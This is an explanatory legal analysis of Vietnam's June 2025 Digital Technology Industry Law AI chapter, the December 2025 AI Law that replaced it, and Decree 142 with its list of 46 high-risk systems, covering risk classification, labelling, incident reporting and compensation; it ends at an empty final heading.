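# Vietnam's AI Law of December 2025 and the AI Chapter of the Digital Technology Industry Law It Replaced

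## What did the June 2025 Digital Technology Industry law say about AI?

Vietnam's *Law on the Digital Technology Industry* (2025), No. 71/2025/QH15 (the DTI Law), contained a five-article chapter on artificial intelligence (AI). The National Assembly passed the law on 14 June 2025, and most of it took effect on 1 January 2026. On 10 December 2025 the Assembly passed a separate Law on Artificial Intelligence, No. 134/2025/QH15 (the AI Law), which has 35 articles according to VnExpress' *National Assembly passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The AI Law took effect on 1 March 2026 and expressly repealed the DTI Law's AI chapter, which had been in force for two months.

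### How Vietnamese law is layered

A law passed by the National Assembly ranks below the Constitution and above anything the executive issues. Such laws often set duties in general terms and leave the details to the Government (the cabinet), which sets them out in decrees. The Prime Minister issues decisions, and ministers issue circulars and decisions within their own fields. A company may therefore not know how to meet a legal duty until a decree or a ministerial list appears.

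The AI chapter of the DTI Law, Chapter IV, relied on all of these layers. The Government was to write the requirements for the riskiest systems, the Prime Minister was to issue a national AI strategy, and the Ministry of Science and Technology (MoST) was to list the AI-made products that had to carry a mark. Earlier AI policy had relied on the lower layers alone. The law firm Tilleke & Gibbins' *AI Regulations Come into Focus in Vietnam’s Draft Law* (2025) begins its account in January 2021, when the Prime Minister issued Decision No. 127/QD-TTg, a national AI strategy running to 2030. Ministries then had to write guidance and technical standards, but four years later the country still had no comprehensive legal framework for AI.

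### An industrial law with an AI chapter

Most of the DTI Law aims to build the digital technology industry. It offers tax, land and credit incentives, sets up technology zones, supports training, and favours digital products in public purchasing. It also repealed parts of the 2006 Law on Information Technology. One chapter promotes semiconductors, and another treats digital assets, including crypto assets, as property under civil law. *National Assembly adopts Law on Digital Technology Industry* (2025), from Vietnam's Ministry of Science and Technology, presented Vietnam as the first country with a separate law on this industry and linked the law to Politburo Resolutions 57 and 68.

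The law treated AI as one of the industry's products, and one the state wanted more of. Article 28 makes developing AI systems and building AI data centres eligible for special investment incentives. It took effect on 1 July 2025, six months before any duty in Chapter IV. The law covers domestic and foreign organisations and individuals involved in the industry in Vietnam, but excludes activities that serve only national defence and security.

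### How the AI chapter changed in drafting

The Ministry of Information and Communications, then in charge of the bill, consulted the public from 2 July to 2 September 2024, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. Draft 4.0 of the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Luật Công nghiệp công nghệ số*, from August 2024, already had an AI chapter. The chapter opened with two general principles and put both systems that could harm people and systems with very wide reach in a single high-risk category.

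The Government sent its own draft to the National Assembly on 25 September 2024, under submission 492/TTr-CP. The Assembly's *Bảng so sánh dự thảo Luật Công nghiệp công nghệ số* compares this draft with a later one. The September draft had five articles on AI (64 to 68) and six principles, and it separated high-risk systems from "high-impact" ones. Like Draft 4.0, it placed eight duties on every developer, whatever the risk of the system. These included assessing safety risks before supplying a system, checking regularly for security holes, keeping logs, warning users of certain dangers and looking after the quality of training data. Providers and deployers had to meet most of the same duties.

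Early in 2025 the Assembly's Committee on Science, Technology and Environment reworked the bill, placing the AI rules in Articles 49 to 52. The committee added AI to the clause on the law's scope. It exempted people who develop AI systems with open-source code from the developers' duties, and required providers to give users technical documents on how the algorithm works. The September draft had required a label on every digital product created by an AI system, but the committee limited this requirement to the types of product on a ministerial list.

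The final law kept the list but dropped the open-source exemption, the technical documents and the eight developer duties. It added an article on the national AI strategy and a duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, neither of which was in the September draft or the committee's redraft. *The law regulating the principles of developing and controlling artificial intelligence* (Tô, 2025) counts 51 articles in the version that passed, six fewer than in the draft of 9 May 2025. The vote was 441 of 445 in favour.

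### Chapter IV, article by article

Article 41 lists seven principles. AI must serve human prosperity and happiness, treat people fairly and respect their rights. It must be transparent, accountable and explainable, and must not exceed human control. The other five concern cybersecurity, data protection, the ability to control algorithms and models, risk control throughout a system's life cycle, and compliance with consumer law and other law. The September draft also said that AI must not replace human control, but the final text dropped this. A principle on saving energy was also removed from the chapter. Ministers were to give guidance on the principles in their own sectors, "based on practical conditions", with no deadline. The article has no test for when a system is explainable enough, so without that guidance a company had little to judge its compliance by.

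**Article 42** gave the national AI strategy a statutory basis. It required MoST to draft a strategy for each period, with yearly implementation plans, for the Prime Minister to issue. Each strategy had to set out objectives, tasks, key programmes and resources. The article placed no duties on companies.

**Article 43** is the core of the chapter. A high-risk AI system is one whose use may, in certain cases, pose risks or cause serious harm to health, to human rights, to the lawful interests of people and organisations, or to public interests and social order. Three kinds of system fall outside the definition:

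- a system designed for one or more specific tasks with a limited scope of impact;
- a system designed to help people optimise the results of their work;
- a system designed to check for errors in work that people have already done, without the aim of overriding their decisions.

Meeting one of the three exceptions is enough, and the one for helping people is very wide. The September draft limited it to systems that improve the result of a human activity already completed, but the final wording has no such limit. For example, software that scores loan applications for a bank officer can clearly damage an applicant's interests, yet its maker could argue that it only helps the officer do the job better. Much of the AI sold to businesses fits that description.

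Chapter IV also named nobody to decide such a dispute. The September draft had required the Government to set the criteria and procedure for identifying high-risk and high-impact systems. The final Article 43(4) required it to detail only the management requirements in Clause 3. The Government could perhaps have defined the two categories indirectly while writing those requirements, but it had no instruction to do so.

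The same gap affects the other category, the large-impact AI system, because the law gives no figure for "large". Such a system has multiple purposes, a large number of users, a large number of parameters (the internal values a model learns in training) and a large volume of data. A general-purpose chatbot with millions of users is the obvious example. The drafts had used the amount of computation used in training instead of parameters and data. The three exceptions do not apply to this category, so a popular multipurpose system would still fall into it even if it only assisted people.

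Clause 3 lists six types of requirements for both categories: technical requirements, transparency in storing and providing information, data governance, supervision and inspection, cybersecurity, and "other necessary requirements". The article gives no further detail. The Government was to set the specifics according to the needs of each sector, so a hospital and a bank could have ended up with quite different rules under the same six headings. A decree could also have used these headings to bring back some of the deleted developer duties, such as log-keeping and data quality, though only for high-risk and large-impact systems.

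Article 44 contained the chapter's only concrete duty that needed no further rule. A system that interacted directly with people had to notify them that it was an AI system, unless they obviously knew already. AI-made products needed an identification mark, recognisable by either people or machines, only if they were on a list issued by MoST. No product needed a mark until the ministry issued that list, and the National Assembly set no deadline for it. This was a much lighter duty for companies than the one in the September draft, which Tilleke & Gibbins had summarised in January 2025 as mandatory labelling of all digital technology products created by AI.

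Article 45 divides the duties among developers, providers and deployers. The official English translation describes deployers as entities "using" AI systems but defines them by their authority to manage a system, so an ordinary chatbot user does not count as a deployer.

| Role under Article 45 | Principles (Art. 41) | Notices and marks (Art. 44) | Management requirements (Art. 43) |
|---|---|---|---|
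| Developer: researches and develops AI systems | All | No | No |
| Provider: markets AI systems under its own brand | All | Yes | For high-risk and large-impact systems |
| Deployer: has authority to manage an AI system | All except control of algorithms and models | No | For high-risk and large-impact systems |

The exception for deployers makes sense, because a company that buys a system often has no access to the model inside it. It is more surprising that a developer that built a high-risk system but left the marketing to another firm only had to follow the principles. The September draft would have given it eight duties. The notice duty also had a gap. If a bank installed another company's branded chatbot, Article 45 made the chatbot's provider, not the bank, responsible for telling customers that they were talking to a machine.

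Chapter IV sets no fines or other penalties, so any punishment for breaking its rules would have had to come from another legal instrument. MoST was to check compliance with the rules on notices and marks, and Article 5 of the law includes handling violations among the state's general tasks.

### AI provisions outside Chapter IV

Four other provisions deal with AI directly. **Article 3(9)** defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with different levels of autonomy and can adapt after deployment. It pursues "explicit or implicit goals" by inferring from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that may affect the physical or electronic environment. The drafts had referred to human-defined goals. The final wording better fits models that learn their aims from data, because nobody has to show that a person set the goal. The September draft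 had also defined AI itself, as technology that simulates human intelligence, but the final law defines only the system. A second sentence in the article classes every AI system as a digital technology product, which ties AI to the rest of the law and its incentives.

Under the policy in Article 4(7), the state is to promote AI across the economy and society, develop it into "a new production method", and adopt its most favourable incentives for AI research, development, deployment and use. The clause does not mention risk.

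Article 12(6) prohibits using, providing or deploying AI systems to infringe national interests, defence, security, social order, public interests, human rights or the lawful interests of others, or to destroy "fine customs and traditions". The September draft had banned more specific practices, including manipulation, fraud, discrimination and the invasion of privacy, and the committee had added the use of AI against humanity. The final version is broader and less precise. A company could have checked its product more easily against a ban on discrimination or fraud than against a ban on harming social order.

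Article 34(2)(đ), printed as "dd" in the English translation, puts high-risk systems, large-impact systems and AI-made products that must be marked into a national database on the digital technology industry, which MoST manages. Under Article 35, organisations active in the industry must update their information every quarter, or when the authorities ask. The database could have become a register of Vietnam's most consequential AI systems, but its entries depended on the definitions in Article 43 and on a product list that MoST had yet to write.

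## Why did lawmakers pass a separate AI law less than six months later?

The Government ordered a replacement for Chapter IV in late August 2025, four months before the chapter took effect, so problems in applying it cannot explain the AI Law. Officials argued that Vietnam needed a comprehensive framework, which five articles in an industrial law did not provide. Their argument is strongest on liability and weaker on legal certainty for companies.

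### From the order to the vote

The idea of a dedicated AI law predated the DTI Law. CESTI's *Khoa học, công nghệ và đổi mới sáng tạo* (2024), a bulletin from Ho Chi Minh City's science department, included an article on whether AI should have its own code. In *Pháp luật về trí tuệ nhân tạo ở Việt Nam*, Phan (2025) called better AI policy and legislation urgent. Phan Trung Lý was a former chair of the National Assembly's Law Committee, but he wrote as a scholar and could not commit the state to anything.

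The Government gave MoST the order in late August, according to Nguyen and Do (2025) in *Vietnam's draft AI Law*. The Assembly's calendar is consistent with that date. On 28 August its Standing Committee, which acts for the Assembly between sessions, added three technology bills to the programme for the October session. The committee's *Resolution 97/2025/UBTVQH15 adjustments to the 2025 Legislative Program* (2025) covers technology transfer, intellectual property and high technology, and responds to Government reports from 15 and 19 August. It does not mention an AI bill.

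Less than three weeks later, on 15 September, Nguyễn Mạnh Hùng, the Minister of Science and Technology, publicly promised an AI law by the end of the year (Khanh Chi, 2025, *AI law to be enacted in 2025*). His deputy, Bùi Hoàng Phương, was more cautious on 26 September, saying only that he expected the draft to reach the Assembly by the end of the year (VietnamPlus, 2025, *Vietnam moves towards comprehensive legal framework for AI*).

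MoST published a draft in late September, and Nguyen and Do say the ministry rushed it out. Version 2.0 of the bill, *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), is dated 6 October, and version 5.0 is dated 10 October. The public had until 20 October to comment, but the Ministry of Justice, which reviews the Government's bills, dated its appraisal 18 October (Bộ Tư pháp, *Báo cáo thẩm định dự án Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo*, 2025, No. 497/BCTĐ-BTP). The appraisal therefore could not have taken account of any comments that arrived in the last two days.

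The Government submitted the bill to the Assembly on 7 November (Chính phủ, *Tờ trình dự án, dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo*, 2025, No. 1039/TTr-CP). The Standing Committee debated it on 17 November, and the full Assembly heard the review by its Committee on Science, Technology and Environment on 21 November. On 10 December, two days before the session ended, 429 of the 434 deputies taking part voted in favour, according to VietNamNet (2025). The bill had been before the Assembly for 33 days, compared with almost nine months for the DTI bill.

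### The official reasons and the June text

In the November debate, the Assembly's chairman, Trần Thanh Mẫn, acknowledged that the DTI Law already had an AI chapter but said that the country still needed a comprehensive framework for research, development, deployment and use, and for a wider AI "ecosystem", according to Việt Nam News' *NA Standing Committee debates draft Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Điện tử và Ứng dụng's *Dự thảo Luật Công nghiệp công nghệ số*, an article on the earlier bill, had already presented the bill's AI chapter as a way both to encourage AI and to reduce its risks, so Mẫn's argument depends on what the chapter left out.

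Chapter IV's clearest omission was liability. It had no rule on who must compensate a person injured by an AI system, so a victim would have had to rely on general civil law. In *Artificial Intelligence Law helps Vietnam enter the race to master technology*, Hạo Thiên argued that scattered rules made it hard to establish who was legally responsible when AI caused harm. The article also quotes Trần Văn Sơn, deputy director of a MoST institute for digital technology, who called a separate law inevitable.

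According to VietNamNet, the bill that Hùng presented to the Assembly treated damage from a high-risk system as damage from a source of extreme danger. Providers and deployers would have had to pay compensation even when they were not at fault, unless an exemption in the Civil Code applied. For example, a hospital patient harmed by a faulty diagnostic system would not have needed to prove that its maker had been careless.

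The June law did leave a gap on legal responsibility, but the committee reviewing the new bill did not think the bill had closed it. The committee's chair, Nguyễn Thanh Hải, warned of disputes over administrative, civil and criminal responsibility. The committee wanted principles for dividing responsibility among everyone involved, including foreign companies that supply AI services across borders. It also wanted the law to distinguish deliberate wrongdoing from unintentional violations and from errors nobody could have predicted.

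Articles 43 and 44 of the DTI Law already dealt with AI risk classification, labelling and openness with users. *Pháp luật về trí tuệ nhân tạo* (Nguyễn Xuân Toàn, 2026) therefore goes too far in arguing that earlier law had no risk classification and no clear requirement to label AI products or be open with users. A fairer criticism is that much of what the DTI Law provided could not yet work without further rules. Hùng's bill supplied some of the missing procedure. It set four risk levels and required providers to classify their systems before release and notify MoST of those with medium or high risk.

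Hạo Thiên also argued that companies and research organisations lacked a stable legal basis for investing in AI and testing it. One company's experience supports this. LuatVietnam, a legal information business, runs an AI assistant that answers questions about Vietnamese law. In *Góp ý Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (Trần Văn Trí, 2025), the company's director said it did not know how to classify the assistant's risk, how to label the assistant, how to manage its training data or who would be responsible for its output. Chapter IV would have helped a little with the first question, since the assistant would probably have qualified for the exception for systems that help people with their work. For the other questions, it offered only general principles and a notice to users.

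But it is doubtful that the AI Law reduced uncertainty. Sơn described it as a framework law that sets principles and leaves room for the Government to regulate the details. Chapter IV worked the same way, so companies would again have to wait for decrees. The Assembly had also started replacing Chapter IV before it applied, so a company that began preparing for it in June had good reason to stop in September.

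**Technological sovereignty** was the reason Hùng stressed most. At the September conference he called the planned law "not just a legal framework but a declaration of national vision", according to VietNamNet's *Vietnam set to pass AI law and updated strategy by year end*. He compared AI to electricity and telecommunications, and said Vietnam must develop its own AI infrastructure, including a national supercomputing centre and shared open datasets. He accepted a role for foreign applications such as ChatGPT, but said specialised applications would have to run on Vietnamese infrastructure.

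The DTI Law already served part of this ambition through its investment incentives and national AI strategy. But Hùng wanted the state to do more than reward private investment, and his plans for public computing and data went beyond Chapter IV. Those plans are a better argument for a broader law than for repealing the chapter, because the Assembly could have legislated for a supercomputing centre and kept Articles 41 to 45 unchanged.

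### What the Party had asked for

According to Việt Nam News, one of the bill's aims was to put Party and State policy into law. The main policy document in this field is *Nghị quyết số 57-NQ/TW*, which the Communist Party's Politburo (Bộ Chính trị) adopted on 22 December 2024. It covers science, technology, innovation and digital transformation, and General Secretary Tô Lâm signed it.

Resolution 57 does not call for an AI law. The areas of law it lists for urgent revision include science and technology, investment, public procurement, the state budget, intellectual property and tax. It treats AI mainly as a technology for Vietnam to master. It sets a goal for the country to be among the top three in Southeast Asia for AI research and development by 2030, and a planned investment fund for strategic industries is to prioritize AI, semiconductors, biotechnology and other fields.

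In the resolution, the Politburo called institutions, meaning laws and policies, a precondition for progress and said they must move "one step ahead". It also told the Party leadership in the Government to work with its counterpart in the Assembly to turn the resolution's policies into law, and to finish most of this work within 2025. That deadline helps explain why ministers wanted a vote in December.

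Resolution 57 does not explain why lawmakers wanted a second law. It was already six months old when the DTI Law passed, and MoST had presented that law, too, as a way to carry out the resolution. An official could equally cite the resolution to support keeping Chapter IV and writing its decrees quickly. The Politburo had also rejected the habit of banning whatever the state cannot manage, which supports light regulation but not any particular kind of statute.

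### Explanations that officials did not give

A merger of ministries probably does not explain the second law, though it may have made a broader law easier to prepare by bringing research policy and the digital industry under one ministry. The Ministry of Information and Communications, which drafted the DTI bill, merged into MoST at the start of March 2025. A ministry that inherits another's bill may want a law of its own, but the merger came more than three months before the DTI Law passed. Hùng had also led the old ministry before he took over MoST, so the same minister backed both laws.

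Foreign laws clearly influenced the content. The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* says the European Union's AI Act influenced the law considerably and that the drafters took many concepts from it. Sơn compared Vietnam's law with those of the EU, Japan and South Korea, and claimed that it was safer than South Korea's basic framework while supporting development much as Japan's did. Officials also valued the status of having a comprehensive law. The Ministry of Science and Technology's *First-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence approved* (2025) placed Vietnam among the few countries with a comprehensive AI framework. A chapter in an industrial law would not have earned Vietnam that status, but none of this shows that a foreign law prompted the August order.

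Funding may also have been a reason. Nguyễn Xuân Toàn lists a national AI development fund among the AI Law's measures, which goes further than the incentives in the DTI Law. But the money Hùng promised in September was to come from the National Technology Innovation Fund, which MoST already ran, and the minister did not say he needed a new law to spend it. At least 40% of that fund's budget would support AI applications, with vouchers for small and medium-sized companies that adopted Vietnamese products.

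The starting date of Chapter IV probably explains more of the hurry. Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam draft AI law for consultation released* (2025) reports that the October draft was to take effect on 1 January 2026 and replace the DTI Law's AI rules. Chapter IV was due to start the same day, so it would never have applied, and companies would not have had to comply with one set of rules and then switch to another soon after. The drafters were evidently in less of a hurry to impose new duties, since the same draft delayed the obligations for high-risk systems by a further 18 months.

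### The case for waiting

Instead of passing a separate law, the Assembly could have amended Chapter IV, much as it planned to amend the laws on technology transfer and intellectual property in the same session. Alternatively, the Government could have issued the decree on high-risk systems first and learned from a year or two of enforcement. A decree alone would not have been enough, because Article 43 gave the Government no mandate to create a system of liability, but the Assembly could have created one by amending the chapter.

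Neither the committee's review nor the comments from FPT Software and LuatVietnam argued for these alternatives, and the press accounts of the Assembly's debate do not record anyone doing so. Trần Vũ Hà Minh (2025) came closest, in *Ý kiến đóng góp về dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo*. Minh, the chief adviser on responsible AI at FPT Software, told a business workshop in October that Vietnam was well behind its neighbours in developing and using AI, and that few people understood both the algorithms and the law. He said that applying the EU's AI Act or international standards straight away was hard even for highly developed countries, and he wanted the state to lead with practical guidelines, templates and sandboxes (supervised trials of new products).

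Minh saw the early stage as a chance to set high standards from the start and did not argue for delay, though those premises could support it. He pointed to an estimate by Amazon's cloud business that nearly 170,000 Vietnamese companies, about 18% of the total, already used AI. He objected to the burden of self-classification, the lack of a definition for the required technical file and the absence of duties for developers. He also asked for a transition of perhaps 12 to 18 months for systems already in use. The final law has grace periods of 12 and 18 months, but the October draft already used both figures for its phased start, so the match does not prove that his request changed anything.

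LuatVietnam's director likewise welcomed the bill as a necessary framework but warned that checks before release could slow the launch of new products. The Assembly's committee shared that concern and also feared higher costs, slower innovation and less investment. So it wanted fewer requirements for technical records and activity logs before release, and a strong shift towards checks afterwards, Anh Huy reports in *Proposal to add regulations prohibiting the use of AI to manipulate elections*.

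The committee favored legislating early over waiting for experience. Hải said that most of the bill suited the early stage of AI in Vietnam because it was a framework law, and Mẫn told the Standing Committee that timely rules were essential to manage risks and protect human rights. But the committee saw a risk of a legal gap if the framework passed without its details, so it asked the drafters to complete the implementing decree and other guidance for the Government to issue promptly.

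## What did the AI law keep, change and drop from the earlier chapter?

The AI Law kept Chapter IV's definition of an AI system, its risk-based approach and its lead ministry, and added the procedures that the chapter lacked. Providers must now classify their systems and report the riskier ones to MoST. People harmed by a high-risk system can claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. The Assembly dropped the large-impact category and the three exceptions to high risk, but the Government has since introduced similar exceptions by decree.

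| Matter | DTI Law | AI Law |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | Machine-based system that infers outputs from inputs | Almost the same definition (Art. 3) |
| Defined parties | Developer, provider, deployer | The same three, plus user and affected person (Art. 3) |
| Lead ministry | MoST | MoST (Art. 30) |
| Risk categories | High-risk and large-impact | High, medium and low risk (Art. 9) |
| Exceptions to high risk | Three | None in the law, some in a decree |
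| Who classifies a system | Nobody named | Provider, which notifies MoST of medium and high risk (Art. 10) |
| Telling users they are dealing with AI | Provider, unless it is obvious | Provider, through the system's design (Art. 11) |
| AI-made content | Provider marks products on a MoST list | Provider marks all audio, images and video; deployer labels imitations of real people and events (Art. 11) |
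| Check before release | None specified | Conformity assessment for high-risk systems (Art. 13) |
| Serious incidents | No reporting rule | Duty to fix and report them (Art. 12) |
| Harm without fault | General civil law | Deployer of a high-risk system pays (Art. 29) |

### Old ideas that returned

The AI Law defines an AI system much as the DTI Law did, according to the full translation in *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) from VGP, the Government's news service. It adds that the system must perform AI functions, and it brings back a definition of AI itself as the electronic execution of human intellectual capabilities such as learning, reasoning and judgment. The added requirement probably changes little, since most software that infers outputs from data could be said to learn or reason.

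Article 4 restores two principles that were dropped while the Assembly was drafting Chapter IV: AI must not replace human authority and responsibility, and developers should aim for energy efficiency. The list of prohibited acts is also more specific again. Article 7 bans, among other things, systematically deceiving people with simulated persons or events, exploiting children and other vulnerable groups, and disabling human oversight. But it also bans any use of AI for an act that other laws prohibit.

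The Prime Minister still issues the national AI strategy, but must now review it at least every three years. The law promises the industry much more than Chapter IV did: public computing capacity, shared data, a national AI development fund, and vouchers and help with compliance costs for small companies. Article 16 requires important applications in essential sectors to run on national AI infrastructure if the Prime Minister lists them. This requirement is narrower than what Hùng, the minister, wanted in September.

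### Three risk levels

A high-risk system is one that can cause significant harm to life, health, lawful rights and interests, public or national interests, or national security. A medium-risk system is one that can confuse, influence or manipulate users because they do not realise they are dealing with AI or AI-made content. Everything else is low-risk. The bill Hùng presented in November had four risk levels.

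The AI law requires the provider to classify its own system before putting it into service, whereas Chapter IV assigned nobody to decide whether a system was high-risk. For a medium- or high-risk system, the provider must also compile a file supporting the classification and notify MoST through a national online portal. A provider that cannot decide on a classification may ask MoST for guidance. The authorities can order a new classification or suspend a system if they find a dishonest declaration.

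Deployers can normally rely on the provider's classification. In VGP's translation they "inherit" it, while in LuatVietnam's English version of the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) they "may inherit" it. In both, a deployer whose changes to a system create new or higher risks must work with the provider to classify it again.

Under Article 9, a system's risk level still depends partly on its number of users and its reach, but scale alone no longer puts it in a stricter category.

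Article 9 alone would have made the high-risk group much larger than it was under Chapter IV, because the maker of loan-scoring software could no longer argue that the software only helps a bank officer. The Government then narrowed the group when it wrote the detailed rules.

### Decree 142 and the list of 46 systems

The Government issued Decree 142/2026/ND-CP on 30 April 2026, and it took effect the next day. It has 46 articles in eight chapters, according to VCI Legal's *Vietnam's New AI Decree 142* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Vietnam* dates the start of consultation to 9 February, 20 days before the AI Law took effect. The Assembly's committee had feared a gap between the framework and its details, and the law was in force for two months before the decree took effect.

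Nam Dương explains in *How are artificial intelligence systems classified?* that, under Article 6 of the decree, a system is high-risk if it belongs to the list that the Prime Minister issues under the AI Law. A provider therefore only has to check whether its system matches an entry on the list, not estimate how much harm the system might do. The provider is still legally responsible for the accuracy of its classification.

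The list came in Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg, which Deputy Prime Minister Hồ Quốc Dũng signed on 30 June and which took effect on 15 August. Between 1 May and 15 August, then, there was no list to make any system high-risk under the decree. Viet Nam News' *Government releases list of 'high-risk' AI systems* (2026) counts 46 systems in six fields:

- 31 in transport, including vehicle control without human oversight, automated traffic signals, and systems with direct access to the monitoring of tunnels, bridges and expressways;
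- seven in ethnic and religious affairs, such as those that score applications to decide who receives policy benefits;
- three in education, which teach from uncontrolled data sources, grade and rank learners automatically, or monitor learners' behaviour using biometric data;
- two in healthcare, both for surgical robots;
- two in banking, which carry out large-value transactions automatically or decide on credit independently;
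- one in litigation, for large-scale biometric identification in public-interest civil cases.

Two-thirds of the entries concern transport. None of the six fields is employment, so software that screens job applicants is not classed as high-risk. The healthcare entries are narrow. A system that helps a doctor read scans is not on the list unless it takes part in surgery, even though it could cause a fatal error.

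### The exceptions return by another route

Article 8(2) of the decree restores part of what the Assembly dropped by excluding certain systems from the high-risk category. The Government's online newspaper, Báo Điện tử Chính phủ, reports in *Danh mục hệ thống trí tuệ nhân tạo có rủi ro cao* (2026) that one of Decision 33's criteria is that a system falls outside those exclusions. A provider whose product resembles an entry on the list could therefore still argue that an exclusion applies.

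Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026) lists systems that may fall outside the high- or medium-risk rules, but doesn't specify which level each exclusion applies to. The list includes office-support tools, internal systems, technical editing, some back-end processing, and AI used in games, films and other creative work. Office-support tools come closest to Chapter IV's exception for systems that help people optimise their work. Chapter IV has no similar exclusions for internal or creative uses.

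The list has a similar effect, because many of its entries depend on automation. Software that makes credit decisions on its own is high-risk, but software that gives a loan officer a score is probably not. Chapter IV would have led to much the same result through its exception for systems that assist people. The company now has a clearer answer, but an applicant whom an officer rejects because of a bad score gains little. The Government can also change the exclusions without the Assembly's approval, which it could not have done with the exceptions in Chapter IV.

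### General-purpose models

Chapter IV dealt with general-purpose AI mainly through the large-impact category, which the AI Law drops without replacing. The AI Law mentions general-purpose models only as something for the state to develop and provide (Articles 16 and 18), and it gives their makers no special duties.

Both October 2025 drafts of the law (*Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo*) covered the research, development, provision, deployment and use of AI systems, and the final law does the same. Decree 142's classification rules therefore apply to a model only when it is a component of a particular system. Firms that build products on a large language model have systems to classify, but a company that only trains the model and licenses it to others does not.

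This did not fully reassure the industry. In May 2026, a letter published by BSA, a trade group for software companies, asked the Government to clarify that general-purpose systems would not count as high- or medium-risk unless they had a specific use that did. The letter also asked for public consultation on the high-risk list and a phased start for new systems, like the one for existing systems. The first request makes sense because a finished chatbot is a system, even if the model inside it is exempt. A general-purpose chatbot does not in itself match any of the 46 entries, but it could easily be medium-risk.

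Two changes to the scope also affect foreign model companies and research laboratories. Version 5.0 of the draft covered AI activities that affected users or organisations in Vietnam, wherever those activities took place. The final text covers activities "in Viet Nam", so its reach over services run from abroad is less certain. Both drafts also excluded internal research and testing, but the final law does not. Decree 142 restores part of that exclusion by exempting research and testing in a controlled environment from labelling.

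### What high-risk systems must do

Chapter IV listed six areas for future requirements, such as data governance and supervision. Article 14 of the AI Law turns most of them into duties for providers of high-risk systems. Providers must manage the system's risks, maintain the quality of training and testing data, keep technical files and logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it and intervene.

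Deployers must use the system for its stated purpose, monitor it and ensure that people can intervene. Both parties must explain to the authorities how it works, and give users and affected people a general description with risk warnings. The law limits that explanation to a functional description, so neither party has to hand over source code or detailed algorithms.

High-risk systems need a **conformity assessment** before release and again after any significant change. For systems on a special list, an outside body must certify that the provider meets the requirements in Article 14. Providers of other high-risk systems may assess themselves or hire such a body. VCI Legal warned in May 2026 that it was unclear which organisations were licensed to do this work. Foreign providers of high-risk systems need a legal contact point in Vietnam, and those whose systems require outside certification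 need a commercial presence or an authorised representative there.

Under Article 27, public bodies must also write and publish an impact assessment, leaving out secrets and personal data, if they operate a high-risk system or one that significantly affects human rights, social equality or public interests. This duty could matter more than the list for a system that helps officials decide on welfare or permits, because it can apply even if the system is not high-risk.

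Medium-risk systems mainly have to meet the transparency rules, and their providers and deployers must explain the systems to the authorities on request. Providers and deployers of low-risk systems have to do this only when there are signs of a violation or of harm to someone's rights or interests.

### Marks, notices and labels

Under Chapter IV, only providers had to give notices and apply marks. Article 11 of the AI Law divides these duties between providers and deployers. Providers must design systems so that people know they are interacting with AI, and must mark AI-generated audio, images and video in a machine-readable form. Deployers must tell the public when AI-made or AI-edited content, including text, could mislead people about whether events or persons are real. They must also put a recognisable label on audio, images and video that imitate a real person's appearance or voice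 or recreate a real event.

This split gives each task to the party best able to do it. A software firm can build a watermark into every file its system produces, but it cannot know whether a customer will use a video as an internal joke or as an advertisement. The provider's marking duty also no longer depends on MoST listing particular products.

Decree 142 lets deployers choose the format of visible labels, according to MLex's *Vietnam finalizes AI implementation decree, relaxes incident-reporting timelines* (2026). Viet Law's *Update Decree 142/2026/ND-CP guiding the Artificial Intelligence Law in Vietnam* lists four kinds of activity that the decree exempts from labelling: technical editing that does not alter the nature of the content, text processing such as translation or error correction, use inside an organisation, and controlled research. VCI Legal reads the marking and labelling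 duties as applying from 1 May 2026 with no grace period.

### Incidents and compensation

Article 12 of the AI Law adds a procedure for serious incidents, which Chapter IV lacked. Developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, while deployers and users must record and report the incident. This is one of the few specific duties that the law gives developers. Chapter IV required them only to follow the principles.

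The decree requires a preliminary report within 72 hours of confirming an emergency or a loss of control, and within five working days for other serious incidents. A full report must follow within 15 days. Viet An Law notes that reporting does not amount to admitting fault. The law's definition of a serious incident includes events that only risk significant harm, but the decree, as the firm summarises it, covers only events that cause such harm, so near misses may go unreported.

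The rule on compensation is the largest change for victims. If a high-risk system causes damage even though everyone managed and used it properly, Article 29 makes the deployer pay. The deployer can then seek the money from the provider or developer, subject to any agreement between them. Exemptions apply if the victim intentionally caused all the damage, and in cases of force majeure or emergency. If a hacker caused the damage, the hacker is liable, jointly with any deployer or provider at fault for letting the attack happen.

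Hùng's bill would have held providers and deployers liable without fault. The final version gives the victim one obvious party to claim from, the deployer, which is usually a local hospital, bank or transport company rather than a distant software maker. This is harder on deployers, because a small hospital would bear the whole cost of a defect it could neither see nor repair if its contract said the supplier owed it nothing. The law encourages liability insurance but does not require it.

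The short list of high-risk systems also limits this protection. Article 29 covers a patient injured by a surgical robot but probably not one harmed by a faulty diagnostic program, who would have to use ordinary civil law.

### Penalties

Article 29 also provides for administrative fines and criminal prosecution, but leaves the details of the fines to the Government. As of early December 2026, the Government appears not to have issued a decree on penalties specifically for AI, though it has issued two penalty decrees in related fields.

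Decree 401/2026 covers the digital technology industry and takes effect on 22 December, according to Báo Văn Hóa's *Vi phạm trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026). The maximum fine is 100 million dong for individuals and 200 million dong (under US$8,000) for organisations. Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Vi phạm hành chính trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026) describes offences that include failing to supply information to the industry database and deliberately obstructing lawful production. These are breaches of the DTI Law, and it is unclear whether the decree covers any breach of the AI Law.

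The other, Decree 415/2026, covers science, technology and technology transfer. It includes penalties for breaking the rules of controlled trials, according to Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Quy định về xử phạt vi phạm quy định trong cơ chế* (2026). These penalties could matter to companies testing AI in a sandbox, but not to a provider that only fails to classify its product. For now the authorities' clearest powers under the AI Law are to order a new classification, suspend a system or have it recalled.

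### One chatbot under both laws

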